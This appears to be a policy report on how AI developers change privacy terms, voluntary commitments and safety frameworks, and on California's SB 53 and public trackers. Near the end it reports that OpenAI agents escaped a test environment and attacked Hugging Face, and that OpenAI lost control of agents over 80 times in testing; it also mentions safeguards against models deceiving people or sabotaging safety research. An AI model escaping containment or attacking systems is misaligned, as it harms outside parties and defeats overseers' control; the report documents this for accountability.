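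Over time, the policies allowed companies to train on more data. Several companies added publicly available information from the internet as a source, and in February 2025 Anthropic made explicit that it also collected personal data about people who did not use its products. Mistral first promised to use "best practices" to filter out personal data, then only "good practices". In May 2025 it also deleted a statement that it made reasonable efforts to de-identify users' data before training. Some changes helped users. For example, OpenAI added documents on opting out of training after the Italian ban.

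A policy records what a company discloses, which may not match what it does. A developer that adds "publicly available information" to its policy may have been training on it for years, in which case the edit makes the policy more accurate. Mistral may have stopped de-identifying data, or its lawyers may have wanted to promise less. Tao and colleagues also left out usage policies, so their count covers promises about data but not about what customers may do with a model.

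*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six companies could change their terms at any time with 30 days' notice, and could change the service itself without notice. AI companion apps can give users less notice of new terms. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied six companion services and found that Grok's terms treat a new "Effective Date" at the top of the page as sufficient notice for users worldwide. Grok was also the only one of the six to keep its old terms online, which makes its changes easy to research even though users can easily miss them.

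Even people who know about a practice may not act. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of letting companies train on their data. Some of the others may not have minded, but many misunderstood what opting out would do.

### Public promises, private compliance

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make voluntary promises about testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it met the criterion. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of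 company and criterion. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The 22.9% figure must be wrong, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three criteria, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

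A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a developer has good reason not to describe its security in detail. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products. Some commitments, such as "advancing privacy", were so broad that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

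The companies had made these promises about as publicly as possible, but outsiders could confirm only about half of the criteria. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises later report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months.

### Watching what models refuse

A company can change what its model does without editing its terms. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes. It regularly asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues, and records which requests they refuse. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9%, so a sharp rise on one subject is easy to notice.

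The system confirmed that GPT-5 refused less than earlier models, as OpenAI had announced. It also detected two changes OpenAI had not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion pills by post.

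The timing suggests a reason but doesn't establish one, since a routine update to a filter can have unintended effects. Apparent jumps could also be due to chance. Dai and colleagues group the issues into 52 categories and test five systems, counting DeepSeek in English and Chinese separately, which gives 260 refusal rates. If each had a 1% chance of an apparent jump in any round, two or three would appear to jump per round on average. The researchers offer their findings as leads for further investigation. Their method also requires access to the model, so it could not have monitored the version of Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems.

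### Four reversals

Two of the best-known changes concerned military work. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI then dropped that ban, but kept a narrower one on developing or using weapons, in a rewrite of the page that it described as clearer. *The Intercept* reported the change two days later, and within a week an OpenAI executive said the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

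In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it published new principles without that pledge. Two executives wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI but did not mention the removal, which reporters noticed the same day.

Anthropic was responsible for the other two. In early 2025 it removed text about its White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project spotted the deletion, and the news site TechCrunch reported it in March. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section on them.

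That August, Anthropic openly dropped its practice of not training on consumers' chats by default. It gave existing users about a month to decide, and said it would keep the chats of those who allowed training for five years instead of 30 days. Critics complained that the notice had a large "Accept" button and a much smaller training switch that was already on. The change covered new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation could bring it under the new terms.

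| Change | Quiet or announced? | Who brought it to light | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's military ban (2024) | Quiet, within an announced rewrite | *The Intercept* | Criticism, followed by a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge (2025) | The new principles were announced, the deletion was not | News reporters | Objections from staff and human rights groups, followed by a similar Pentagon contract |
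| Anthropic's White House text (2025) | Quiet | The Midas Project | Brief embarrassment and a promise to add a new section |
| Anthropic's training on chats (2025) | Announced to users | Anthropic | Criticism, but no known large loss of users |

These costs are hard to measure. Alphabet's shares fell by about 7% the day after Google changed its principles, but Alphabet had also published disappointing results on the evening of the change. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly since August 2025, but most of it comes from business customers, whom the new training terms did not affect.

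Exposure led to a correction in only one case, and there Anthropic said it had never abandoned the commitments. That supports the sceptics, but publicity has sometimes worked better. In August 2023, users of the video-meeting service Zoom noticed that its terms allowed it to train AI on their content. Within a week, Zoom promised not to train AI on customers' audio, video or chats. Its customers could easily switch to a competitor, and some, such as hospitals and law firms, had confidentiality duties. Publicity probably protects people best when they are the developer's paying customers, which the people most at risk from military AI rarely are.

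Publicity may also affect how a company makes a change. Anthropic's notice period and opt-out gave its users more protection than a silent edit would have, and the Federal Trade Commission had already warned companies about quiet, retroactive changes to AI training terms. The record leaves out any plans that companies may have abandoned because they didn't want to explain them, and any quiet changes that nobody caught.

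Some changes are public but hard to find. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) describes how Anthropic dropped its early promise to define safety level 4 before it reached level 3. At the time, the company's main list of policy changes did not mention this, and the change appeared only in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic objected that it could not change the policy whenever it wanted, because the board had to approve revisions after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Board approval does constrain managers, but it doesn't tell readers what has changed.

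### What companies must publish when they change a safety policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it listed other duties, including a public report before each powerful new model and protection for whistleblowers.

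New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Companies that do sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| Rule | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Maximum penalty |
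|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice | Send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five working days, with a log of what changed and why | For breaking the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

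In Europe the regulator sees the whole framework, but the public may get only a summary. California gives the public more, but a developer can still weaken its framework and release a model under the new terms before it has to explain the change. None of the three rules gives people time to object before a change takes effect or requires anyone to approve it.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach as a first step. Because AI changes quickly, strict rules might soon be out of date, so the state lets companies design their own safeguards and collects evidence for later laws. They concede that California still needs to strengthen its system for independent assessment and get enough information about serious incidents.

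Critics doubt that California can do much to verify compliance with SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law makes companies disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they do it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators had also weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

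The penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million every 26 minutes. A developer could face several penalties at once, but delaying a major release by even one day might well cost more.

### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards at that risk level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

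OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

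OpenAI kept its promise under its own reading, but according to its critics, it weakened the promise by reinterpreting it without changing the wording. A duty to publish modifications does little about such a change, because the company may sincerely believe that it has modified nothing.

A much more serious event occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the act, a developer generally has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody.

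California then turned to older laws. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI in a formal investigation of the attack. The state sued in November. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, which also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

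Unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but the total can pass $1 million if a court counts every customer a company misled. The state also wants an injunction, which could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. The lawsuit shows that a company's public assurances can have legal consequences even when a disclosure law doesn't cover them. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state sued only after an attack that Hugging Face had discovered and reported to OpenAI, so the state did not learn of the problem from a published framework.

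### Anthropic's two policies

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which then still contained the promise to pause.

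Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. As a result, only Anthropic's vague promises were legally binding. Two months later, the company dropped its promise to pause. SB 53's requirement to justify changes probably did not apply, because the promise was not in the compliance framework, but Anthropic gave detailed reasons anyway.

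Anthropic had explained the split before Gallagher criticised it. When it published the framework, it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This defence is reasonable, because if the law punishes a company for failing to meet its own standards, the company has an incentive to set low ones. A separate voluntary policy leaves room for more ambitious goals.

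The defence is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the same announcement that the law ensured such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of the compliance framework, but the promise most people associated with Anthropic was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 still partly covers that policy, because it bans developers from making misleading public statements about managing catastrophic risk.

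Legislators could close much of the gap by requiring developers to publish and justify changes to every safety policy they present to the public, including voluntary ones. The requirement wouldn't have to make voluntary policies enforceable, so companies would have less reason to weaken them.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress could remove these state rules. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out, but President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

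Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress agreed, companies would be free under American law to change their safety policies without explanation. Anthropic also wants a single national standard, but one that would require developers to publish safety frameworks and make it illegal to lie about following them.

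Under a national rule, developers could prepare one document instead of several, and people in every state would get the same information. But the rule would protect them only if it was at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

### Public trackers

With so little official checking, volunteers and nonprofits do much of it themselves. Open Terms Archive, an open-source project that began in the office of France's ambassador for digital affairs, regularly downloads the terms of many online services and publishes the differences between versions. This makes it hard for a company to deny a change, and researchers don't have to rely on whatever the Wayback Machine happened to capture, though someone still has to decide which edits matter.

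The Midas Project makes more of those judgments in its tracker, Watchtower, where it also looks for violations of safety policies. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project took as a sign that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

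Google's framework had not changed, so comparing documents would not have raised that question. The group had to follow test scores and question the company, but still could not inspect the model. Watchtower is also run by campaigners, and companies dispute some of its interpretations, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. An independent body with access to internal records could settle such disputes, but neither California nor the Midas Project can currently provide one.

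A document's format can also make it hard for tracking software to compare versions sentence by sentence. Anthropic first put its compliance framework in an online viewer that made the text hard to copy or download. Laws could require companies to publish every version as plain text at a permanent address, with the changes marked.

No tracker can compare documents that companies keep private. OpenAI has published only extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon, so the two sides could amend the rest without anyone outside noticing.
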